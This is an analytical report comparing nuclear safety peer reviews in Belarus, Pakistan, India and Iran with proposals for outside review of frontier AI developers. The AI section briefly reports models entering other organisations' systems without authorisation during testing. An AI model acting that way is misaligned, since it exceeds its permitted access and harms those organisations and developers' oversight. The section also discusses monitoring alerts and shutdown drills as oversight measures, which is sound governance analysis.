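Opponents of the plant were selective too. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant complied in the 2018 stress test and that the assessment was "overall positive". Antanas Guoga, a Lithuanian member of the European Parliament, wrote that the same test had found "numerous deficiencies" in the design (Guoga (2018), in *EU stress tests on the Ostrovets nuclear power plant*). In a joint press release, ENSREG and the Belarusian regulator praised Belarus for taking part "in a constructive and transparent manner", according to Belarus in Focus' *The EU positively assessed the Belarusian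 NPP's stress test results* (2018). They were praising the government's conduct during the review, but supporters could easily mistake this for praise of the reactor.

### What might have satisfied Lithuania

Guoga also argued that the plant's existence undermined the security of neighbouring states. No safety review could answer that objection, because even a perfectly run plant would still belong to a government allied with Russia and be 50 km from Vilnius.

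Reviewers might have settled some of the narrower disputes if Belarus had given them different access. A site review would have had to compare the three finalist sites, including how many people near each might need to evacuate, before Belarus licensed construction in September 2013. Lithuanian specialists would have had to help set the questions. To settle the dispute over the reactor vessel, Belarus could have published the handling records and test results and let specialists chosen by Lithuania examine the steel.

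On operating safety, Belarus could have published the full Pre-OSART findings with the grades from the return visit, and agreed not to load fuel until ENSREG had confirmed that the important improvements were complete. Lithuania would also have had to name a result that would end its opposition, but it does not appear to have done so. Belarus therefore had little reason to expect that more openness would persuade Lithuania.

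ENSREG's review came closest to meeting these conditions. It included the Lithuanian regulator, published questions and answers, and sent experts back to check the work. ENSREG's members, including Lithuania, adopted the March 2021 report by consensus, according to the European Commission's *ENSREG approves the preliminary report on the Astravets nuclear power plant* (2021). Regulators from the two sides could thus agree that the plant had made progress, even though their governments still disputed whether it should run.

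Belarus kept cooperating with the review after the EU imposed sanctions over its disputed 2020 election, and admitted the EU's experts twice in 2021. This cooperation is better evidence that a hostile government will accept scrutiny than any IAEA mission Belarus hosted, because Belarus did not choose friendly reviewers and could not keep the report private. But Belarus had already started the first reactor, so the findings could no longer delay its start-up. No later ENSREG visit is publicly known, and the reviewers known to have examined the plant's operation since 2021 came from WANO's Moscow Centre and from Russia. Lithuania still has no published account of whether Belarus has carried out the last five recommendations.

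## Evidence from states at odds with the non-proliferation system: India, Pakistan and Iran

India, Pakistan and Iran have all invited the IAEA to review how safely they run their nuclear power plants, despite disputes with other governments over nuclear weapons. Those disputes are deeper than the one between Belarus and Lithuania, which was about the safety of a power plant.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India and Pakistan never joined and later built nuclear weapons, so they could join now only by giving them up. But a country does not have to join the treaty to receive an IAEA safety review. The IAEA was founded 13 years before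 the NPT took effect and offers reviews to its member states, including India and Pakistan.

The years in this table come from the IAEA's list of OSART missions. Every plant was on a site or list that its government had agreed to place under safeguards.

| Mission | Plant | Safeguards | Main published criticism | Follow-up | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 1985, 1989 | Karachi | 1969 agreement | None | Unclear | Brief account by the plant |
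| Pakistan 1996, 1999 | Chashma 1 in 1996, probably also in 1999 | 1993 agreement | None | Unclear | None known |
| Pakistan 2004 | Chashma 1 | 1993 agreement | Low standards, weak management, unfinished procedures | Unclear | IAEA summary |
| Pakistan 2015 | Chashma 1 | 1993 agreement | Unsafe behaviour, diesel generators, procedures | December 2017 | IAEA summary, Pakistani account of the follow-up |
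| India 2012 | Rajasthan 3 and 4 | Due by 2010 | Fire doors, cables, testing, emergency centre | February 2014 | IAEA summary |
| Iran 2018 | Bushehr 1 | 1974 agreement | None | Listed without a date | None known |

A later edition of the list gives 2020 as the date of Pakistan's latest mission. That date is probably a mistake, because Pakistan does not mention a 2020 OSART mission in its own account of the reviews it hosted in those years.

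### Karachi: reviews as a route to Canadian help

A Canadian company built Pakistan's first power reactor, near Karachi, largely with Canadian government finance. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from another reactor that Canada had supplied, and Canada tightened its export rules. Mian (2000) explains in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* that from December 1976 Canada would supply only countries that joined the NPT or accepted safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. Pakistan, which had secret weapons facilities, refused. Canada then cut off fuel, spare parts and technical help.

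Pakistan began running the reactor on its own fuel in 1980. The IAEA could not keep track of this fuel with its existing equipment, and in 1981 it announced that it could no longer rule out the diversion of plutonium. Pakistan accepted some extra cameras and fuel counters, and by early 1983 the agency could again certify that there was no diversion. Pakistan hosted its first OSART mission two years later.

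*Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, Hussain's account from the plant itself, reports that the OSART teams of 1985 and 1989 both found that the plant conformed to IAEA operating standards. OSART teams do not certify plants in this way, so the account is probably too generous. An ASSET team, which studied past failures, also visited in 1989 and made several recommendations. Pakistan used them to draw up a repair plan and asked the IAEA to arrange foreign help. In May 1990 Canada agreed to assist, but only through the IAEA and only with work the agency had suggested. The reviews thus gave Pakistan a way around an embargo it had brought on itself by refusing wider safeguards.

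Canada interpreted "safety" narrowly. It allowed inspections, studies and expert visits, but Hussain complained that it did not treat replacing worn parts in the refuelling machine as a safety matter. That machine has to hold back the reactor's coolant while it changes the fuel.

The reviews also brought Pakistan unwelcome attention. In May 1992 the IAEA sent Canada a report on the improvements the reactor needed to be acceptably safe. Canada's nuclear regulator concluded that continued operation was "imprudent", the word the IAEA had used about Kozloduy a year earlier, and Canada's ambassador passed this opinion to Hans Blix. Pakistan kept the reactor running. Pakistan's own regulator had already limited it to about 60% of its capacity because of a sagging fuel channel. Staff removed the channel under Canadian supervision in 1993. The reactor closed in August 2021.

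Mian suspects that Pakistan also wanted to keep the plant open as a source of Western technology, some of which it could have copied for a plutonium-production reactor at Khushab. He has no evidence that Pakistan copied any of it.

### Chashma: published faults

The January 2004 mission went to Chashma 1, a 300-megawatt reactor of Chinese design. Most of the reviewers came from Western or central European countries, and an observer came from China. According to the IAEA, the team found that staff were well educated and open but accepted low standards and did not always follow procedures, including those for radiation protection. Managers needed to spend more time in the plant and enforce the rules. The team also thought the plant suffered from its isolation from the rest of the nuclear industry.

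The reviewers presented these findings in Islamabad on 29 January. Six days later A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Pakistan had let foreign reviewers criticise its management of a power plant while its government was dealing with a major proliferation scandal.

The 2015 team's experts came from Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, with none from Western Europe or North America. In its summary, the IAEA still criticised the plant. It said that managers needed to challenge and correct unsafe behaviour, and that the plant needed to monitor the reliability of its emergency diesel generators more systematically.

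Reviewers returned to Chashma in December 2017. The Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *National Report for Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2022), Pakistan's report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, says the plant had dealt with or was dealing with 97% of the findings. It also says the plant had made insufficient progress on learning from operating experience, 13 years after the 2004 team had asked for an effective programme for this. After the 2017 visit, managers began meeting daily to screen problems and approve corrections.

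The same report describes the results of several WANO reviews, which operators usually keep private. At Karachi in December 2017, WANO's team found that staff had broken important procedures during tests of the emergency diesel generators. It also found that the plant had failed to fix long-standing equipment problems and that its leaders had not set high enough standards. The report also describes faults that WANO found at Chashma in 2018. Russia and Belarus published much less about WANO's visits to their plants. Pakistan therefore did unusually well on the fourth of the five tests, whether a host publishes criticism, although it wrote the summaries itself and could have left out some findings.

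### Rajasthan: India's one mission

India hosted its only OSART mission from 29 October to 15 November 2012, at Units 3 and 4 of the Rajasthan plant, two 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors in service since 2000. The experts came from seven European countries and Canada, which had cut off nuclear help to India after the 1974 test.

According to the IAEA, the team praised the backup cooling connections the plant had added after Fukushima. It wanted better inspection of fire doors, better care of cables, more thorough equipment tests and deeper analysis of the causes of past events. It also asked the plant to upgrade its emergency control centre so staff could keep working there after an accident.

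Dozens of workers at the site had been exposed to radiation in separate leaks earlier that year, according to The Peninsula's *IAEA team inspects nuclear plant after radiation leak* (2012). The mission covered radiation protection, but the IAEA's published conclusions do not mention the leaks. India offered two much newer reactors for review instead of Unit 2, which dated from 1980.

The managers said they would accept a return visit in about 15 months. The reviewers returned on schedule, from 3 to 7 February 2014, according to *Inspection of Nuclear Sites* (2015), a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament.

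### Civil and military reactors

India, unlike Pakistan, has kept some of its power reactors outside safeguards. In March 2006, as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States, it undertook to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside, where the government could use them to make weapons material. In return, supplier countries lifted their ban on nuclear trade with India in 2008. Rajasthan 3 and 4 were among the 14 and were due to come under safeguards in 2010.

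Braun writes in *Security Issues Related to Pakistan's Future Nuclear Power Program* that all of Pakistan's commercial plants operate under safeguards. Pakistan continued this practice with a fifth reactor at Chashma, for which the IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards (Dawn, *IAEA's board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant*). Khushab, which makes plutonium, is a separate site. Pakistan could therefore let safety reviewers into any of its power plants without bringing them near its weapons programme.

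There are two reasons to doubt that India waited until 2012 to host an OSART mission because it had both safeguarded and unsafeguarded reactors. It already had safeguarded reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan when the OSART programme began, and could have offered one of those. It had also evidently let engineers from foreign operators into reactors that safeguards inspectors could not enter, since WANO had reviewed all of India's plants by 2012 and all eight of the reactors outside safeguards were running by then.

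### Why Pakistan invited the IAEA more often

Dependence on foreign help explains the difference better. Canada's embargo hit both countries, and both had a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran badly. According to figures in Mian, by the end of 1997 Karachi had been available to produce only 28.6% of its potential output over its lifetime, and Rajasthan 1 only 23.1%. But India had enough engineers and factories to build its own reactors, while Pakistan had played no part in designing or building the Karachi plant and needed outsiders to keep it safe. Pakistan continued to receive aid for decades, including a project in which the IAEA reviewed ageing equipment at Karachi.

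Aid does not fully explain why Pakistan invited reviewers, however. The country hosted its first mission five years before Canada relented, and it kept inviting reviewers to Chashma, which had a willing Chinese supplier.

Domestic protest helps to explain the timing of India's review. The Statesman's *IAEA team to conduct safety review of two atomic plants* (2012) reported that officials expected the visit to address protesters' fears, which had grown since Fukushima. But the largest protests were at Kudankulam, a new Russian-built plant at the southern tip of the country, and a Pre-OSART mission there would have addressed those fears more directly than a visit to Rajasthan. There is no comparable evidence that protest influenced Pakistan's invitations.

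The legal independence of the two countries' regulators does little to explain why they hosted missions. Pakistan created an independent nuclear regulator by law in 2001, after it had already hosted four of its six missions. According to Hussain, the previous regulator was responsible for arranging an independent review of the Karachi plant every five years with the help of international experts, such as an OSART team. A weak regulator may therefore have more reason to bring in foreign experts. In India, members of parliament were still asking in 2015 whether the government would give the regulator statutory status.

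Both countries have since let the IAEA review their regulators. In India, an IAEA team found a strong commitment to safety but warned that the planned growth in nuclear power would make oversight harder (IAEA). A team that returned to Pakistan in 2022 found that the country had carried out all 13 recommendations and 29 of the 31 suggestions from 2014, but the team still wanted more attention to decommissioning and radioactive waste (IAEA 2022).

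Pakistan joined WANO in 1989 and, like India's operator, works with the Tokyo Centre, so two nuclear-armed rivals belong to the same regional centre for reactor safety. Nobody can work out exactly how much each motive mattered from only two countries that differ in so many ways.

### Bushehr and the closed sites in Iran

Iran, unlike India and Pakistan, belongs to the NPT. Its only working power reactor, Bushehr 1, is a Russian-built VVER-1000. In early 2010, before the reactor started up, Iran invited senior regulators from seven countries to examine its nuclear regulator. The IAEA (2010) noted that the review covered only the regulation of Bushehr, so the team did not look at how the regulator supervised Iran's enrichment plants.

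The OSART mission followed in 2018, the year the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Iran met the first test by inviting reviewers. However, no report of their findings appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers saw or whether the plant acted on their advice.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

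Bushehr stayed open to safeguards inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes an inspection there from 1 to 3 June, part of the agency's regular quarterly checks. The site accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared facilities, and inspectors had no access to the other 19 during the same reporting period.

Iran argued that military threats made normal safeguards impracticable. It has some reason to worry that information about its sites could help an attacker, and it objected to an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). But danger does not fully explain which sites it closed. Ten of the 19 were not damaged in June 2025, including laboratories where Iran had experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s. Iran reported attacks on Bushehr in March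 and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, yet inspectors were there a few weeks later.

The Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that, according to Iran's foreign ministry, inspectors visited Bushehr again in early November. Days later, the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

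Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei attributed the inspections at Bushehr to Iran's safeguards obligations and its contract with Russia, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). The same safeguards obligations apply to the sites closed to inspectors, so the contract more likely explains the access to Bushehr. Russia supplies the reactor's fuel, and Iran risks little by showing inspectors a plant that plays no known part in enrichment.

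These were safeguards inspections, and no safety review at Bushehr is publicly known to have taken place since the attacks. Iran's recent conduct therefore shows only that it admits inspectors to one power plant while keeping them out of the sites that matter most to a weapons programme, not that it separates safety from safeguards.

### Where safety and weapons overlap

Pakistan is the clearest example of a state that can open its safety practice to outsiders while hiding its weapons work. Over three decades it invited foreign reviewers, accepted their criticism and published some of it, while refusing safeguards on its military sites. India did the same on a smaller scale. The single mission to Iran adds little evidence because its findings are not public.

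The separation was easiest where power plants and weapons facilities were in different places, but it sometimes broke down even at Karachi. In early 1989 the reactor spilled 40 tons of heavy water, almost a third of its supply. Safety reviewers were concerned with such a leak because it could expose workers to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. But tritium can also increase the power of some nuclear weapons, so the IAEA worried that Pakistan might have diverted some of the water, and it introduced new safeguards the next year, according to Mian. A plant manager therefore has a reason to hide such a leak from both safety reviewers and safeguards inspectors.

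The three countries offer little evidence about facilities that serve both civilian and military purposes. The closest example is India's eight power reactors outside safeguards, but WANO's reports on them are confidential.

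## Evidence by analogy: what the nuclear record implies for AI developers

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can serve both civilian and military purposes, as can India's eight unsafeguarded reactors. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these "frontier" models by training them on huge amounts of data. Several researchers and executives have proposed that outsiders examine this work using methods borrowed from the nuclear industry.

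### Proposals and objections

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues called for an international oversight body like the IAEA. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many discuss the IAEA as a model. Supporters want such an agency to set standards, check compliance and help countries cooperate. Much of the debate is about verification, meaning whether outsiders could detect a state that broke an agreement. In the nuclear field, safeguards inspectors do this work, not OSART teams.

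Other proposals come closer to a safety review. Brundage et al. (2026) want third parties to assess developers' safety and security practices, because outsiders cannot reliably judge the companies' claims. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation and concluded that voluntary schemes could also reduce the risks from AI. They made recommendations to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

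People outside the nuclear industry have considered copying its peer reviews. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chairman of the presidential commission on the disaster said the commission might suggest that oil companies set up a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American operators' association (Claims Journal, 2010). The new body would have supplemented strong federal regulation rather than replacing it.

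Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies dominate the field. According to Hatz, they also point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and to the lack of agreement about AI's risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the industry might capture any agency set up to oversee it.

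The objections about tracking and enforcement are stronger against safeguards than against safety reviews, since hosts voluntarily corrected many of the faults that OSART teams found. The objection about speed applies fully to safety reviews, because an OSART mission takes at least three years from the first letter to the last visit, while leading AI developers release new models several times a year.

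### Outside review at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have four layers: internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

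In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The host of an OSART mission chooses the plant but not the reviewers, whereas a company under the accord can apparently choose both its auditor and what the auditor looks at.

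On 9 November several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository.

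The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also examined American companies' models before their release. Its experts work for a foreign government, but one closely allied with the United States.

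According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the US government was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria by August 2026. OSART teams, by contrast, tie each criticism to a published standard.

The table applies the five tests to these arrangements.

| Test | White House accord | Paris Call | British pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites reviewers | Yes, by a set date | Where the developer considers it appropriate | Yes, by some American companies |
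| Gives up the choice of subject and scope | No | No | Unclear |
| Shows real work | Depends on the contract with the auditor | Promises tests of models, not observation of staff | Tests of the model only |
| Publishes the result | Reports go to the company's board | Non-sensitive findings | Some findings |
| Acts on unwelcome findings | The board committee is to ensure it | No shared limit that would require action | Not known |

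There is no public sign that American specialists have reviewed a Chinese developer's safety practices at its invitation, or the reverse, so the two most important rivals do not appear to have met even the first test with each other. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

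Foreigners can test many Chinese AI models without an invitation because the developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Nobody could examine a Soviet reactor that way. But outsiders learn little from a downloaded model about how its developer trains staff, handles warnings or decides that a model is ready for release.

### Conditions that helped nuclear operators cooperate

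Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt operators that had done nothing wrong, and American law strengthened this effect. The Price-Anderson Act requires all US plants to help pay for a very large accident at any one of them, which Devanney argues in a blog post made them one another's insurers. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In a presentation on why INPO works, its former head James Ellis lists insurance rates, numerical grades and confidentiality among the pressures on members.

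This condition holds only weakly for AI developers, which have had embarrassing incidents but no accident on the scale of Chernobyl. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. The accord that followed asks companies to prevent this behaviour, so shared embarrassment may have encouraged them to sign. But customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another, so its rivals may gain.

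**Little competition for customers.** A Canadian engineer can help the Kola plant without losing Ontario any customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same people around the world, so this condition does not hold for them. Competitors can still cooperate, though. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers, and Simpson and colleagues count aviation among the industries in which joint safety bodies were key to better results. More worryingly, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several American nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, so newcomers may not accept peer review just because established companies do.

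**Agreed safety standards.** AI has no equivalent of the IAEA standards yet. The Paris signatories have promised a common framework for evaluating models, and the standards due in January are internal to each American company. China might also distrust standards written by American companies. Hatz cites the view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

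Even without a shared standard, reviewers could begin by checking whether staff follow the developer's own rules. The IAEA team at Daya Bay found several faults this way in 1996.

**Hosts can show some safety practices without giving away the product.** A visitor who watches a shift handover at Leningrad does not learn how to build an RBMK. An AI company could similarly let visitors watch a drill for shutting down a model. Showing other safety work would reveal more about the product, because the methods for testing and correcting a model are often part of what makes it good.

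American AI companies have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying their models through distillation, the common technique of training a model on a stronger model's answers. An American company that suspects a rival of copying it this way will hesitate to let Chinese engineers use an unreleased model, even under supervision.

History gives some support to that caution. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing information about complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This condition therefore holds for procedures and records but not for the models or the methods used to train them.

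**Separation from military work.** Pakistan could admit reviewers to its power plants because it made plutonium elsewhere. India is a partial exception, since WANO reviewed its unsafeguarded reactors, but those reviewers came from other operators, not from a rival's government. AI developers mostly don't meet this condition because their civilian and military work is harder to separate. The same model can help a hospital and an army, and the same staff and computers may work on both civilian and military versions.

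### Three weeks at an AI developer

Suppose a Chinese developer invited 12 foreign specialists, three of them from American companies, to spend three weeks at its main site on OSART terms. An international agency would choose the team, and the developer would choose the site. The visit might look like this:

| Subject | What reviewers read | What they watch | What they ask | What the host withholds |
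|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Rules for stopping a training run, and a log of past stops | A night-shift handover and a shutdown drill | Who can stop a run without asking a manager? | Training data, code and methods |
| Testing before release | The test plan and a list of unresolved problems | Staff running and grading a routine test | What happened the last time a model failed? | Model weights and direct use of unreleased models |
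| Learning from incidents | Edited reports on the past year's incidents | A meeting to establish the cause of one of them | Has the same fault happened before? | Customers' names and security flaws not yet fixed |
| Staff and managers | Training records and job descriptions | A lesson for new employees | Has anyone delayed a release over safety? | Personnel files and military contracts |

For example, a developer's rules might require staff to check every automatic alert about a model's behaviour within an hour. Reviewers pick 40 alerts from the previous month and find that staff checked 28 in time (70%). Ten of the 12 late checks were at night, when only one person was on duty. The reviewers recommend a second night post. When they return 18 months later, they pick another 40 alerts, find that staff checked 38 in time (95%) and grade the issue as resolved.

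The American government could reasonably conclude that the company had people watching its models, let foreigners see an unflattering record and fixed the problem. It could not conclude that the alerts caught every dangerous action, because the team did not examine the software that produced them. It also could not rule out a more dangerous project at another site. By the return visit, the staff would be supervising newer models, so the grade would be evidence about the organisation rather than any particular model.

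Reviewers would learn more from the visit if they could choose which night to come and which month's records to sample. A developer could allow this without revealing anything about how it builds models.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The nuclear cases that most strongly support the comparison are those where political relations were worst. The Soviet Union let foreign teams into its oldest VVERs while it was still a rival superpower, and Belarus admitted EU regulators while under EU sanctions. Neither country had to trust the reviewers' governments or discuss weapons. Many of the faults reviewers found, such as ignored procedures and absent managers, could occur in any organisation that runs complicated machinery, including an AI company.

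AI reviews would also be easier to organise in one respect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. At the rate of OSART missions around 1990, reviewers could cover ten AI companies in less than two years, which would make it harder for a host to hide a weak site.

Developers might have their own reasons to invite reviewers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and other industries to argue that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. A favorable review could also reassure customers, although the Belarusian case shows how easily a host can present a narrow review as approval of everything.

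However, the nuclear hosts that accepted the harshest criticism usually needed something from the reviewers' countries. Bulgaria needed money, Pakistan needed Canadian help and China needed experience. American AI companies lead their field and would expect to learn little from a Chinese team. Chinese developers are only months behind and could learn more, but American companies would be reluctant to teach them. China invited reviewers to San'ao in 2025, which shows that a country may keep inviting them after it has caught up, but it did so through a programme it had already used for 36 years.

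The most serious objection is that an OSART-style team would not examine the model, where much of the danger may lie. Reviewers of training and shift handovers would not have discovered the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. Western analysts later found signs of it in Soviet data, but AI developers still cannot fully explain how their models work, so even outsiders with good data might miss a similar fault.

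Some of the proposals that Hatz reviewed would address this by dividing the work between private auditors, who would examine management and security under public supervision, and public bodies, which would run the model tests that matter most for safety. Allies could do both kinds of review, as Britain's tests of American models suggest. The United States and China could begin by reviewing only management, since that would not require either country to hand over a model. This could improve how a developer responds to warnings, but it would leave a rival government about as uncertain about the model as Lithuania was about the Ostrovets reactor vessel.
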